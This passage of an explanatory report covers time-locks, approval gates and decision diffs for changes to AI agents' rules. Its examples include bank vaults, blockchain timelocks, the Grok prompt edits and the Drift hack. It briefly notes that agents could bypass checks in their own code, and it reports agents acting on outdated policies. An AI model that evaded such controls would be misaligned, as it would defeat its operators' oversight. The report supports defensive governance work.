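# Time-locks on policy changes to AI systems, and the checks that run before a change takes effect

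## What a policy amendment is, and why one might delay it

A time-lock holds an approved change to an AI system's rules for a set period before the change can take effect. During that period, people or programs can examine the change, and someone with the authority to cancel it can do so. There is little direct evidence of such locks in AI products. Most knowledge of them comes from blockchain software, which has used them for years, and some comes from software release practice and administrative law.

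In this report, a policy amendment is any change to the rules that govern what an AI system may do, whichever file or component contains them.

### What counts as an amendment

The most familiar case is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its documentation page *System prompts* that the Claude apps load one at the start of each conversation and that the company updates it periodically. A model's users can therefore get different rules while its name stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has two prompts, dated 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

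A permission rule sits outside the model and determines which actions the model can take. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by calling other software) that may process refunds of less than $500. The rule is a single statement in a policy language, and an amendment can change just the number. In a similar AWS example with a limit of 1,000, the developer puts the rule into force with two commands, one to add it and one to deploy it.

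Guardrail rules block an action, raise a warning or call in a person when a condition is met. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) lists one that sends any payment above a set threshold to a human. The framework classes this rule as "hard", meaning that a violation always leads to a block or an escalation, whereas a "soft" rule only adds a risk signal for the system to weigh along with the context. Changing the payment rule from hard to soft would therefore be a policy amendment, even if the threshold stayed the same.

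A written constitution may sit above such rules and set the broad limits. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Laurent Goujon (2026) proposes an "agentic constitution" for AI agents inside large companies, in which a designated human role defines how much autonomy the agents have. An amendment might let agents change live network settings without asking anyone. Goujon is an architect at IBM, and his book is a conceptual preprint that reports no measurements, so it is more useful as an example of careful design than as evidence of how such a system would work in practice.

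Finally, a model update counts as a policy amendment when it changes how the system follows its rules, even if their wording stays the same. Model updates and wording changes often ship together. Opus 4.7, for example, was released on 16 April 2026 with a revised system prompt for the Claude app (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*), so any difference in the app's behavior afterward could have come from the new model or the new prompt.

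It matters a good deal whether an amendment loosens a policy, letting the system do more than before, or tightens it, letting the system do less. The direction is obvious when a number changes, as when the refund limit goes up, but it may not be when a prompt is reworded. The practical way to find out is to run the old and new versions on the same test cases and list the ones they decide differently. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling corporate AI agents while they run, calls this list a "decision diff" and includes in it the cases that a new policy newly allows, denies or sends for review.

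### The life of a change

Suppose a company wants to raise its agent's refund limit from $500 to $1,000. The change is *proposed* when somebody drafts the new rule. A self-directed system, meaning an AI system that pursues tasks without step-by-step instruction, may also propose changes to its own rules. The change is *approved* when whoever has the authority agrees to it. In many set-ups, the next step is to run the deploy command.

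A time-lock adds a waiting period between the approval of a change and its execution. The approved change goes into a queue and cannot be executed until the period ends. While the rule is *queued*, everyone concerned can know what it says, but it does not yet apply. Law makes the same distinction, and *VeriWeave Govern* includes it by recording when a legal source becomes available separately from when its provisions start to apply.

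While the change waits, reviewers can put it through a verification cycle, a complete round of checks that ends in a recorded pass, fail or request for revision. A canceller, a party with the power to stop a queued change, can remove it. Some designs also have an emergency path that lets an urgent change skip or shorten the wait. If nobody cancels the change, a person or program puts it into effect, or *executes* it, once the wait ends.

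In symbols, if *q* is the moment of queuing, *D* the delay and *x* the moment of execution, the lock enforces

*x* ≥ *q* + *D*.

A refund rule queued at nine on Monday morning with a 72-hour delay can execute at nine on Thursday morning at the earliest. It can also execute later, because the delay alone sets no deadline.

The *effect time* of a change is the moment the system's behaviour starts to follow the new policy, which can be later than its execution. If the system reads its prompt only when a conversation starts, conversations already under way may continue under the old text. Goujon's design has a similar gap because its agents act on signed permits. When operators reverse a faulty policy, they must also revoke the permits the system issued under it, or agents could keep using them.

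A time-lock depends on an enforcement point, the component that decides which version of the policy is in force and can reject any other. Something similar already exists for permission rules. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway outside the agent's own code intercepts and evaluates each action the agent attempts through it. The gateway would be a sensible place for a time-lock, though it would have to check a rule's age as well as its content. A prompt that any engineer can edit in place has no enforcement point, and adding a waiting period to the staff handbook would not create one.

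One reason to delay a policy change is that it takes effect quickly. Goujon observes that a change of this kind goes live without any redeployment and immediately alters what every agent in its scope may do. He concludes that the usual committee for approving IT changes cannot be used unchanged, and he proposes that two people approve any change that loosens a policy before it is made. A time-lock adds an interval in which those two people, or others, might discover that they were wrong.

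### Vaults

Nineteenth-century bankers faced a version of this problem. Combination locks kept out people who didn't know the combination, so robbers targeted the people who did. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* traces time locks back to at least 1831 but reports that bankers were slow to adopt a device that "barred friend as well as foe". They changed their minds after a run of robberies in the late 1860s in which bank managers were kidnapped.

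James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, explained the reason for a delay in his July 1875 patent, *Improvement in time-locks* (Google Patents). Burglars can force whoever holds the combination to open the door. With a time lock, no one can open it until a set hour, so forcing that person is pointless. Sargent's dial could be set for up to 48 hours, long enough to last from Saturday night to Monday morning. In May 1875, robbers in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, held a banker's family hostage but left without getting into the vault, because the bank had installed a time lock a few days earlier.

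Sargent's design has features that any software version also needs. He mounted the time lock alongside an independent combination lock, and the door opened only when both had released. With a time lock alone, anyone could have walked in once the set time arrived. Similarly, a delay on a policy change does not replace approval. Because a time lock can fail by staying shut, he also preferred two clock movements, so that if one stopped by accident the other would still release the bolt.

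*Improvement in locks for safe and vault doors* (Google Patents), by another inventor of the period, addresses the risk that the cashier would leave the time lock unset, in which case it protected nothing. In this design, locking the combination lock set the clock automatically. A delay on policy changes has the same weakness if staff must remember to apply it.

The time-delay lock came later, and by the usual account Sargent built the first in 1880. A vault time lock opens at a preset hour, whereas a time-delay lock opens a fixed interval after somebody enters the right code. Some electronic models require the code twice, once to start the timer and again to open the door when it has finished. A software time-lock resembles a time-delay lock, because queuing a change starts the clock and a separate step executes the change afterwards.

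A time-lock protects a bank vault mostly through the delay itself, because a robber can't easily wait in the bank until the vault opens. But a week's delay doesn't hinder the author of a bad policy amendment, so a time-lock on amendments helps only if someone reviews them before they take effect.

Blockchain developers adopted the idea for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that vote on software changes, with approved changes executing automatically. In a DAO with a time-lock, an approved change first waits in a public queue, where members can inspect it, object to it or withdraw their money before it runs.

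### An edit to Grok

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what can happen when nothing enforces a wait. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began to bring up largely unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of these questions, which were about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

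xAI posted an explanation late the next day, which the technology news site VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of xAI's internal policies. The company already had a code review process for prompt changes, and according to the statement that process "was circumvented in this incident". Newsday (2025) attributes the edit to an xAI employee, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the company reversed it. As VentureBeat noted, xAI gave neither the wording of the edit nor any account of how it got past review.

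xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems missed. None of these is a time-lock. The statement says nothing of any interval between publishing a change and running it.

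It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote. He was right in a limited sense, since xAI left its prompts open to view and outsiders caught the problem, but they caught it after the new rule was live.

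The May measures did not prevent the next failure either. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a thread in which the Grok team explained that an update on 7 July to code upstream of the bot had changed its behaviour. Grok produced replies with Nazi references. The update was active for 16 hours, according to NDTV. One of its instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for that text in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the repository update automatically with each deployment. The repository was still public that autumn and had last been updated on 2 September.

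A time-lock would have stopped the May edit only if the editor could not bypass it. A person who can bypass review can probably also bypass a waiting period in the same review tool. If the enforcement point itself had rejected any prompt that had not spent, say, a day in the queue, the edit would at least have been visible before it ran. The July change reached Grok through code rather than through the prompt file, so a lock on the prompt file alone would have missed it. That is a good reason to define a policy amendment by its effect on the system's behaviour.

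### Neighbouring controls

People easily confuse a time-lock with the other controls in this story, and most real systems would combine several of them.

Approval rules determine who must agree to a change. Sargent worked on this too. His 1868 patent, which the Hagley Museum holds with its model, let two people each have a different combination, so that the vault opened only when both were present. Goujon's two signatures apply the same idea. But two people can sign within a minute of each other, and both can be mistaken or under pressure from the same boss.

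A rate limit restricts how often a policy can change. Goujon argues for a minimum time between changes that loosen a policy, so that agents don't flip back and forth between incompatible rules. He bases this argument on an analogy with control theory. With only a rate limit, the first change after a month without any still takes effect immediately.

Logging creates a record that people can check after a change. xAI's GitHub repository is a kind of log, and events in July showed that a log can be incomplete without anyone noticing until something goes wrong. Rollback restores the earlier policy, as xAI did in February and May. It corrects future answers but can't take back those people have already read, and in the refund example it would not recover the money.

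A time-lock acts earlier than rollback, while the amendment is still only text. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people check during it, how long they need to finish, and whether anyone can and will reject the amendment.

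## How a time-lock works

OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* describes each step of the company's time-lock for Starknet, a blockchain network. OpenZeppelin publishes ready-made components for blockchain programs, and *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber, 2026) calls its libraries a de facto standard. The time-lock is a smart contract, a program that all the network's computers run in the same way, so no single operator can quietly skip a step.

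### From Unset to Done

A change in this lock is always in one of four states. It is Unset until somebody queues it. Queuing moves it to Waiting and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the change automatically becomes Ready. It stays Ready until somebody executes it, which makes it Done. Cancelling a change sends it back to Unset. A proposer can queue it again, but the timer starts from zero.

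While a change is Ready, the old rule still applies and a canceller can still stop it.

The lock also has a minimum delay. The proposer sets the delay for each change, which can't be shorter than the minimum. If the minimum is two days, a proposer who is nervous about a big change can set a delay of a week, but no proposer can set a delay of only an hour.

A time-lock works only if there is no other way to make the same change. OpenZeppelin therefore has the lock carry out the change, and advises that the lock own whatever it protects. An engineer who kept a separate key to the protected program could change it without going through the queue.

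### Who can do what

Proposers queue changes, cancellers stop them, and executors run them once they are Ready. An administrator can grant and revoke these roles. The accounts that start out as proposers automatically become cancellers too, which helps when they notice their own mistakes. But a team that wants a change is unlikely to stop it, so a lock meant to act as a check needs at least one canceller outside that team.

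The executor has little to decide, because the content of the change and the earliest time it can run are already fixed. OpenZeppelin lets the owner open this role to everyone, though it urges caution. Opening the role prevents a sole executor from blocking an approved change by never running it, but it also lets whoever acts first choose when the change runs.

A change can also have a predecessor, another change that must be Done before it can run. A company could queue a new fraud check and a higher refund limit together, with the fraud check as the predecessor. If a canceller then removed the fraud check from the queue, the higher limit could not run either.

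### The two conditions

When a proposer queues a change, the lock computes an identifier for it with a hash function. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs that produce the same string. If someone edits one digit of a refund limit, the hash changes completely.

OpenZeppelin identifies each change by a hash of its content, its predecessor and a "salt", an arbitrary extra value. The lock rejects a second change with the same identifier, so repeating a change requires a new salt. For example, a shop that raises its refund limit every December and lowers it every January needs a new salt each year.

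To execute a change, the executor resubmits its content. If the content differs at all from what the proposer queued, its hash won't match any Ready change and the call will fail.

The whole mechanism comes down to two conditions. With *q*, *D* and *x* as before, let *c*<sub>q</sub> be the content that the proposer queued, *c*<sub>x</sub> the content that runs, and *h* the hash function. Then the lock enforces

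*x* ≥ *q* + *D* (the timing condition)

*h*(*c*<sub>x</sub>) = *h*(*c*<sub>q</sub>) (the content condition).

With only the timing condition, a proposer could queue a harmless change, let reviewers read it for three days, and then swap in a different one. The content condition prevents this by requiring the change that runs to be the one in the queue, but without the timing condition, that change could run a second after it was queued.

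### Expiry

Because the timing condition sets no deadline, a change that somebody queued in January and forgot about could still run in September, long after anyone last checked it. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, which covers a newer lock for a network called Sui, closes this gap with a fifth state, Expired. A change there stays Ready only for a set period, and after that nobody can execute it. If *G* is the length of this period, the timing condition becomes

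*q* + *D* ≤ *x* < *q* + *D* + *G*.

OpenZeppelin notes that changes never expire in its time-lock for Solidity, the main programming language of the Ethereum blockchain, so a designer who wants expiry has to add it.

The Sui lock also handles the content condition differently. It stores the full content when a change enters the queue, and the executor supplies only the identifier, so there is no second copy that could differ from the first.

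### Changing the lock itself

The delay is a setting that somebody must be able to change. In OpenZeppelin's time-lock, once set-up is over, the only way to change it is to queue the new value and wait out the old delay.

Suppose a manager could change the delay directly. At 09:00 she cuts it from 72 hours to zero, and at 09:01 she queues and executes a new policy. This satisfies the timing condition, but nobody has had time to read the policy.

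If a time-lock has a 72-hour delay, and a change that cuts the delay to zero must also go through the lock, an administrator who queues the cut on Monday at 09:00 can execute it on Thursday at 09:00. A policy she queues after that can run at once, but no sooner than if she had queued it directly on Monday. Every later policy can also run without the delay, however, so a proposal to shorten the delay deserves a closer look than most.

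The Sui lock adds some protections against mistakes. It fixes each change's deadlines when the change is queued, so shortening the delay later doesn't speed up changes that are already waiting. It caps the minimum delay at 60 days. Without the cap, a typo that set the delay to 60 years would take 60 years to correct. It also rejects an expiry period of zero, which would prevent any change from running, including one to correct the expiry period.

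The same reasoning applies to the roles. The Starknet lock is its own administrator, so changes to the roles can go through the queue. A second administrator account can help with the initial set-up, but OpenZeppelin says this account should give up its role promptly. If it kept the role, it could remove every canceller during a wait, leaving nobody able to stop the pending change. The Sui lock keeps the list of role holders in a separate component, so a designer has to check whether changes to that list also wait.

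### The same lock on an AI agent's rules

Everything described so far is already done on blockchains. Applying it to an AI agent's rules is a proposal, although most of the parts exist separately.

A policy engine could serve as the lock's enforcement point. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue for an engine outside the agent that evaluates each proposed action before the agent can take it. They point out that a prompt makes a violation less likely but can't prevent one, and that an agent that can write code could in principle bypass checks in its own program. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The AWS gateway from the previous section is a working product of this general kind.

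In the proposed design, the policy engine holds a rule bundle, a numbered package with the system prompt, the permission rules, the guardrail rules and the exact version of the model. The proposer queues the hash of a new bundle, and the engine loads a bundle only if the lock has released its hash. Only the lock can write to the setting that names the active bundle.

Stiehle and colleagues have built a similar system for blockchain software that several organisations share. Each organisation runs its own private tests on a proposed version and then votes. The deployed program's network address depends on a hash of its code, so a version that differs from the tested one will have a different address. One master contract contains the addresses of all the others, so changing any of them also changes the master's address. A rule bundle could work the same way, by hashing each file and then hashing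 the list of hashes. Their architecture also includes an optional time-lock, which gives each organisation time to react after the vote.

A policy engine should also accept releases from only one specific lock. OpenZeppelin warns that in the simplest way of using the Sui version, someone with the right roles could create a second lock with no delay and send a change through it.

A time-lock is weaker on a company's own server than on a blockchain, where many independent computers agree on the time and on the state of the queue. An administrator of the server might be able to change the clock or edit the database. Someone has to limit what administrators can do and keep the agent away from the lock.

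The other weakness is that the hash covers files, while the purpose is to control behaviour. If a vendor updates a model without changing its name, and the bundle records only the name, the agent starts to act differently but the hash stays the same. Text that the agent fetches while it works, such as a help page, isn't in the bundle either. The content condition guarantees only that the reviewed files are the ones in force.

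### Raising a refund limit

Suppose a shop wants to raise its customer-service agent's refund limit from $200 to $500. The $200 limit is in rule bundle 41, which is in force. The lock has a delay of 72 hours, chosen only for illustration, and a Ready change expires after another 72 hours.

| Time | Event | State of the change | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The support team queues bundle 42 | 42 is Waiting | $200 |
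| Tuesday 15:30 | A reviewer finds a mistake and a canceller removes the bundle | 42 is Unset | $200 |
| Tuesday 17:00 | The team queues a corrected bundle, 43 | 43 is Waiting | $200 |
| Friday 16:40 | The executor tries to run bundle 43 and the lock rejects the call | 43 is Waiting | $200 |
| Friday 17:00 | The delay ends | 43 is Ready | $200 |
| Monday 09:15 | The executor runs bundle 43 | 43 is Done | $500 |

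The mistake on Tuesday was that bundle 42 also let the agent give refunds on gift cards, which bundle 41 had forbidden. The reviewer found it in the decision diff. The team corrected it in an hour and a half, but this delayed the change by a day and a half because bundle 43 has a different hash and had to wait its full 72 hours. The delay is annoying when the fix is trivial, but if the lock let small fixes keep their place in the queue, somebody would have to decide what counts as small, and the content condition would no longer hold.

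The team could have executed the change on Friday at 17:00 and gone home, but they wanted to be at their desks when it went live. The expiry period gave them until Monday at 17:00 to execute it.

### When behaviour actually changes

On Monday at 09:15, the policy engine starts to allow refunds of up to $500. But if the agent started a conversation at 09:05, its prompt still gives the old limit, so it tells the customer that a $350 refund is impossible and doesn't change its answer before the conversation ends at 09:50. For this conversation, the effect time is 35 minutes after execution.

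If *L* is the longest time that any part of the system keeps using the old rules after *x*, the change is fully in effect only at *x* + *L*. If the change loosens the rules, some customers may be refused a refund during this gap that the new rules allow. If it tightens them, the agent may attempt things that are now forbidden. A policy engine with up-to-date rules would block these attempts, but one using a stored copy of the old rules would let them through.

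In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents act on an outdated policy. They made an allowed action forbidden, or a forbidden action allowed, for teams of two, four or eight agents. They ran 240 evaluations under each way of handling the policy. In half of them, the current policy allowed the action the task required.

Agents that worked from a cached policy, a copy saved before the change, broke the current policy in 120 of the 240 evaluations and completed none of the 120 actions it allowed. When the agents reread the policy before acting, they broke it once in 240 evaluations and completed all 120 allowed actions.

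The experiment shows that a correct change to the policy has no effect if the agents don't read it. The 50 per cent failure rate comes from the design, since the cached copy was wrong every time and the action was currently forbidden in half the cases. The rate does not measure how often deployed agents work from old rules.

The researchers also tried a stricter arrangement, in which the agents reread the policy and a gate then checked each proposed action against the current version. This removed the last violation, but only 83 of the 120 allowed actions got through. In a separate test, agents submitted actions they had prepared under the old policy, and the gate stopped all the forbidden ones. When the agents received an explanation of what was wrong and one chance to try again, they completed none of the 120 allowed actions. Blocking outdated actions is therefore much easier than getting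 an agent to continue correctly when the rules change halfway through a task.

A time-lock can help a little here, because operators know days in advance when a change might take effect and can plan to clear stored copies and end long conversations then. They also need to decide what happens to tasks under way. Kaptein and colleagues point out that some violations consist of a sequence of steps, such as reading confidential data and then sending an email outside the company. If the rules change between the two steps, the designer has to specify which version applies to the pair.

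### Drift: a delay of zero

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026. That was the company's estimate, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). A five-person Security Council controlled the exchange's administrative settings, and any two members could approve a change.

The security firm BlockSec explains in *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) that attackers misled two council members into signing approvals in advance. The attackers kept the signatures until they were ready, then used them to take administrative control. Because the council's delay was zero, the takeover took effect immediately. The attackers then withdrew the money in about 12 minutes. By the time Drift suspended deposits and withdrawals, as Garcia (2026) reports in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*,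 the money was gone.

The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs writes in *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) that Drift removed its delay on 27 March, five days before the attack, when it moved the council to a new configuration. BlockSec describes the same move as planned, prompted by a change of members, and agrees that the delay was zero at the time of the attack. But BlockSec wrote before Drift had published a full account and doesn't mention an earlier delay, so TRM Labs is the only source for the claim that there was one.

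If the delay *D* is 0, every change meets the timing condition. Changes still need approval and are still recorded, but the record appears only when the change takes effect, which is too late for anyone to use it to prevent damage from a harmful change.

Both firms argue that a delay would have given people a chance to notice the takeover and intervene. This is plausible, because the transfer of control would have been in a public queue for hours or days, and customers could have withdrawn their money. But the firms are guessing that someone would have noticed. The attackers had been preparing for three weeks and could easily have waited longer. Two council members had already mistaken the request for a routine one, and they might have made the same mistake when they saw it in the queue.

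The signatures at Drift had no time limit and existed before anyone queued a change. An expiry period like the one in the Sui lock would not have helped by itself, because it starts only when someone queues a change. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke. For an AI agent's rules, this means an approval should specify the hash of one bundle and expire after a few days.

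### UPCX: a lock with a way around it

In April 2025, the payment platform UPCX lost 18.4 million of its own tokens, worth about $70 million. The security firm Halborn thinks the attacker had probably obtained a private key, the secret that controls a blockchain account. The account could upgrade the platform's software. The attacker installed a malicious upgrade, then used an administrative function to withdraw the tokens.

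According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025), UPCX delayed users' withdrawals by 24 to 72 hours and governance proposals by seven days, but had no delay on administrative functions, including upgrades. The upgrade removed the waiting period on withdrawals, and the withdrawal followed.

This part of the story is unconfirmed. The paper is a preprint that relies on news pages, and elsewhere it gives the withdrawal delay as seven days. Halborn doesn't mention any delay.

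If the account is right, the lock failed because it delayed withdrawals but not changes to the software that enforced the delay. Anyone who could replace that software could remove the delay without changing its setting.

A delay on upgrades might have let UPCX's staff see the malicious version before it ran. They could then have moved the tokens to a safe address, as they did with the remaining ones after the theft. It is less clear whether they could also have cancelled the upgrade. Wango and colleagues write that a single wallet controlled all the core upgrade permissions, and if only that wallet had been able to cancel upgrades, the thief would have had that power too. Halborn recommends requiring several keys for such an upgrade, which would have made the theft harder.

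An AI agent's rules could have the same hole. A company might make every change to the refund limit wait 72 hours but let any engineer on the platform team install a new version of the policy engine in five minutes. Changes to the engine's code, and to the configuration that specifies which lock it uses, have to go through the same queue as changes to the rules.

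## What can be checked before a change takes effect

OpenZeppelin's lock moves a change from Waiting to Ready when the delay ends, whether or not anybody has read it. A gate, which is a condition at the enforcement point, fixes this by blocking the change until someone has recorded a pass for it.

### A timer and a gate

Let *v* be the moment at which reviewers record a pass for the exact content in the queue. With *q*, *D* and *x* as before, a lock that has both a timer and a gate enforces

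*x* ≥ max(*q* + *D*, *v*).

If nobody ever records a pass, *v* never arrives and the change can't run.

A gate alone isn't enough either, because a change can then take effect as soon as the pass is recorded, which might be a minute after someone queued it. A manager who wants the change live by Friday can ask for a shorter test run, and two colleagues can record the pass before anyone outside their team has seen the text. A delay guarantees some time for review by people who are slow or whom nobody thought to ask. A gate can also hold a good change in the queue indefinitely if the reviewers don't finish.

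*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that carry memories, beliefs and rules over from one task to the next. A verifier labels each proposed change VALID, INVALID or INDETERMINATE. A change is INVALID if the verifier finds a contradiction, such as a signature from someone without authority, and INDETERMINATE if there is no contradiction but some required evidence is missing. Only a VALID change can go on to activation. The proposer can leave an INDETERMINATE change in the queue and try again, because the missing evidence, such as a signature, may still arrive.

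A passed check can also become outdated before the change takes effect. Suppose reviewers compare rule bundle 44 with bundle 43, which is in force, and an urgent bundle 45 replaces 43 while 44 is still waiting. Their results describe a change from 43 to 44, but activating 44 would now replace 45. He and Yu propose that the system confirm, at activation, that the version in force is still the one the proposal started from. If it isn't, the proposer normally has to start again. They specify this check but haven't built it.

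### Who signed it, and what they may sign

A program can check a change's signature and hash within milliseconds. He and Yu's verifier took about 6 milliseconds in its default test, with all the evidence already in memory. These checks prove only which key somebody used to sign the change and that the text is still the same.

A validly signed change can still be forbidden. Suppose a shop has a rule that its agent must never disclose a customer's address to another customer, and nobody may remove that rule. An engineer with authority to submit amendments queues the rule's deletion and signs it correctly, but her authority doesn't extend to this rule. He and Yu prove the general point with a case of this kind.

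The list of protected rules then needs protection too. Otherwise, one amendment could take the address rule off the list and a second could delete the rule. He and Yu's guarantee that a protected rule survives a series of changes holds only if every policy in the series protects that rule, and they say they have not proved resistance to gradual weakening.

One test of how much a check of origin misses used 576 generated records: 240 valid changes, 240 invalid ones and 96 with evidence missing. A checker that examined only where a change came from accepted 80 per cent of the invalid ones. It didn't check what the change did or whether the signer had authority for that particular change. The full verifier classified all 576 records correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because one generator produced both the records and their labels from the policy that the verifier implements.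 The 80 per cent figure also depends on the mix of invalid changes tested, since eight of the ten kinds had faults outside what the simpler checker examined.

Integrity checks have to cover the context of an approval as well as the rule's text. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that an approval must freeze the security context that the reviewers saw. If the refund agent gains a new payment tool after the reviewers approve a rule about refunds, the rule covers more than they agreed to, even though its wording hasn't changed.

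### Rules that contradict each other

Consider two rules for an office agent:

- Refuse if the data are confidential and the recipient is outside the company.
- Allow if the action is sending an email and the sender has authorisation.

The two rules conflict when an authorised employee asks the agent to email a confidential file to an outside supplier, though each looks sensible on its own.

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, built a system that finds such conflicts before a new rule can take effect. In VEPA, a language model proposes changes to an agent's guardrail rules after the agent makes mistakes, and an ordinary program checks each proposal. A rule consists of a condition on a fixed set of fields, such as recipient or tool, and a decision to allow or refuse. Write *r* and *r′* for two rules with opposite decisions, and Scope(*r*) for all the events that *r* applies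 to. The rules conflict if

Scope(*r*) ∩ Scope(*r′*) ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one possible event falls under both.

The program can find conflicts without trying every possible email by comparing the rules field by field. Each rule accepts certain values in the fields it mentions and any value in the others, so two rules overlap exactly when, for every field, there is at least one value that both accept. The refusal above restricts the data and the recipient, while the permission restricts the action and the authorisation. They have no field in common, so some emails match both. Adding "and the recipient is inside the company" to the permission removes the conflict, because no value of the recipient field then satisfies both rules. When VEPA's checker finds a conflict, it rejects the proposal and returns the conflicting pair to the language model for its next attempt.

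*VeriWeave Govern* resolves overlaps between rules by a fixed order, in which deny beats review and review beats allow. When the researchers removed the priority of denials in a test, the system wrongly allowed 21 per cent of all cases. The fixed order is safe, but a new permission may do nothing in cases that an old prohibition covers, and its author may not notice.

A policy can be free of conflicts and still be terrible. A single rule that allows everything conflicts with nothing. VEPA therefore keeps a new rule inactive until enough labelled past cases agree with it. If *s* cases support a rule and none contradict it, VEPA's estimate of the rule's error rate is

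1 − 2<sup>−1/(*s*+1)</sup>.

The rule becomes active when this falls to 5 per cent or less, which takes 13 supporting cases. One contradicting case raises the requirement to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. There is no set waiting period, so a rule about a common situation may become active almost at once, while a rule about a rare one may take months.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate is a median, so a rule right at the 5 per cent threshold is about as likely to have a true error rate above 5 per cent as below it. The language model may also have seen some of the cases that count in the rule's favour before it wrote the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, as a stricter option, counting only cases that arrive after the rule was written.

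The researchers tested VEPA on three collections of recorded agent behaviour, with 3,293 examples in all, each labelled safe or unsafe. The examples arrived in rounds. In each round the system judged a new batch, then received the correct labels for half of it and updated its rules. The researchers repeated this with five different orderings. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the system wrongly permits or wrongly refuses an action.

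On a mixture of all three collections, VEPA scored about 0.86 on the cases its active rules covered. Two rival systems that store their lessons as prose scored 0.80 and 0.78 on the same cases. VEPA's updates turned 3.8 per cent of previously correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with 8.5 and 7.5 per cent for the rivals. Removing the program that checks proposals lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03. VEPA scored only 0.76 on one of the three collections, so rules that never contradict one another can still produce many wrong decisions.

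### The decision diff

The next check is the decision diff, the list of test cases that the old and new policies decide differently. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers. VEPA's regression check does, and it is narrower, because it counts only cases that the old policy decided correctly and the new one gets wrong.

Suppose a shop lets its agent pay a refund without asking anyone if the request meets two conditions. All other requests go to a member of staff. The proposed amendment changes both lines:

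| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | at most $100 | at most $300 |
| Payment method | is "card" | is not "gift card" |

The proposer wants to raise the limit and to include customers who paid by bank transfer. The shop runs both versions on six cases:

| Case | Request | Old decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60, card | pay | pay |
| 2 | $250, card | staff | pay |
| 3 | $250, gift card | staff | staff |
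| 4 | $80, bank transfer | staff | pay |
| 5 | $290, payment method unknown | staff | pay |
| 6 | $400, card | staff | staff |

The decision diff contains cases 2 and 4, which the proposer intended, and case 5, which a reviewer should question. In case 5, the agent would pay out $290 without knowing how the customer had paid, because an unknown method is not "gift card" and the request therefore meets the new condition. VEPA's rule language has the same problem, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that anyone writing a negative condition must explicitly exclude "unknown". Adding that exclusion removes case 5 from the diff.

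A tester who had left out case 5 would have seen only the two expected changes, so the source of the cases matters as much as their number. *VeriWeave Govern* proposes rerunning a frozen set of cases against each new bundle before it goes live. It also stores a hash of the policy with every decision, so that operators can replay an old request under the policy that applied at the time. The replay will produce the same decision if the evidence and the evaluation date are also the same.

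VeriWeave's evaluation illustrates the danger of writing one's own test cases. The researchers generated 60,000 synthetic cases, in 30 independent runs of 2,000, with correct answers built in. VeriWeave decided 98.9 per cent correctly and allowed nothing it should have stopped, while ordinary permissions based on a user's role got 58.6 per cent right. But the built-in answers followed the same ideas about evidence and review as VeriWeave, which role-based permissions cannot express.

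In the second, harder test, two people independently judged 150 invented scenarios, based on EU and Austrian rules, without seeing any system's answers. They agreed with each other every time and with VeriWeave 80 per cent of the time. In the other 30 cases, VeriWeave sent for review a request that both people would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with the two people in 97 per cent of cases. The developers' draft labels had also been too cautious in 30 cases, so a replay scored against those labels would apparently have shown nothing wrong. Both tests measured how well a fixed policy decides, not how often a decision diff catches a bad amendment.

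### Rules in code and rules in prose

In the refund example, a program could check every combination of payment method and amount instead of only six cases, so nobody would need to think of case 5 in advance. The payment method can be card, bank transfer, gift card or unknown, and the rules distinguish three ranges of amount: up to $100, above $100 and up to $300, and above $300. That makes twelve combinations. The old rule pays in one of them and the new rule pays in six, so the complete decision diff has five entries, two of which involve an unknown payment method.

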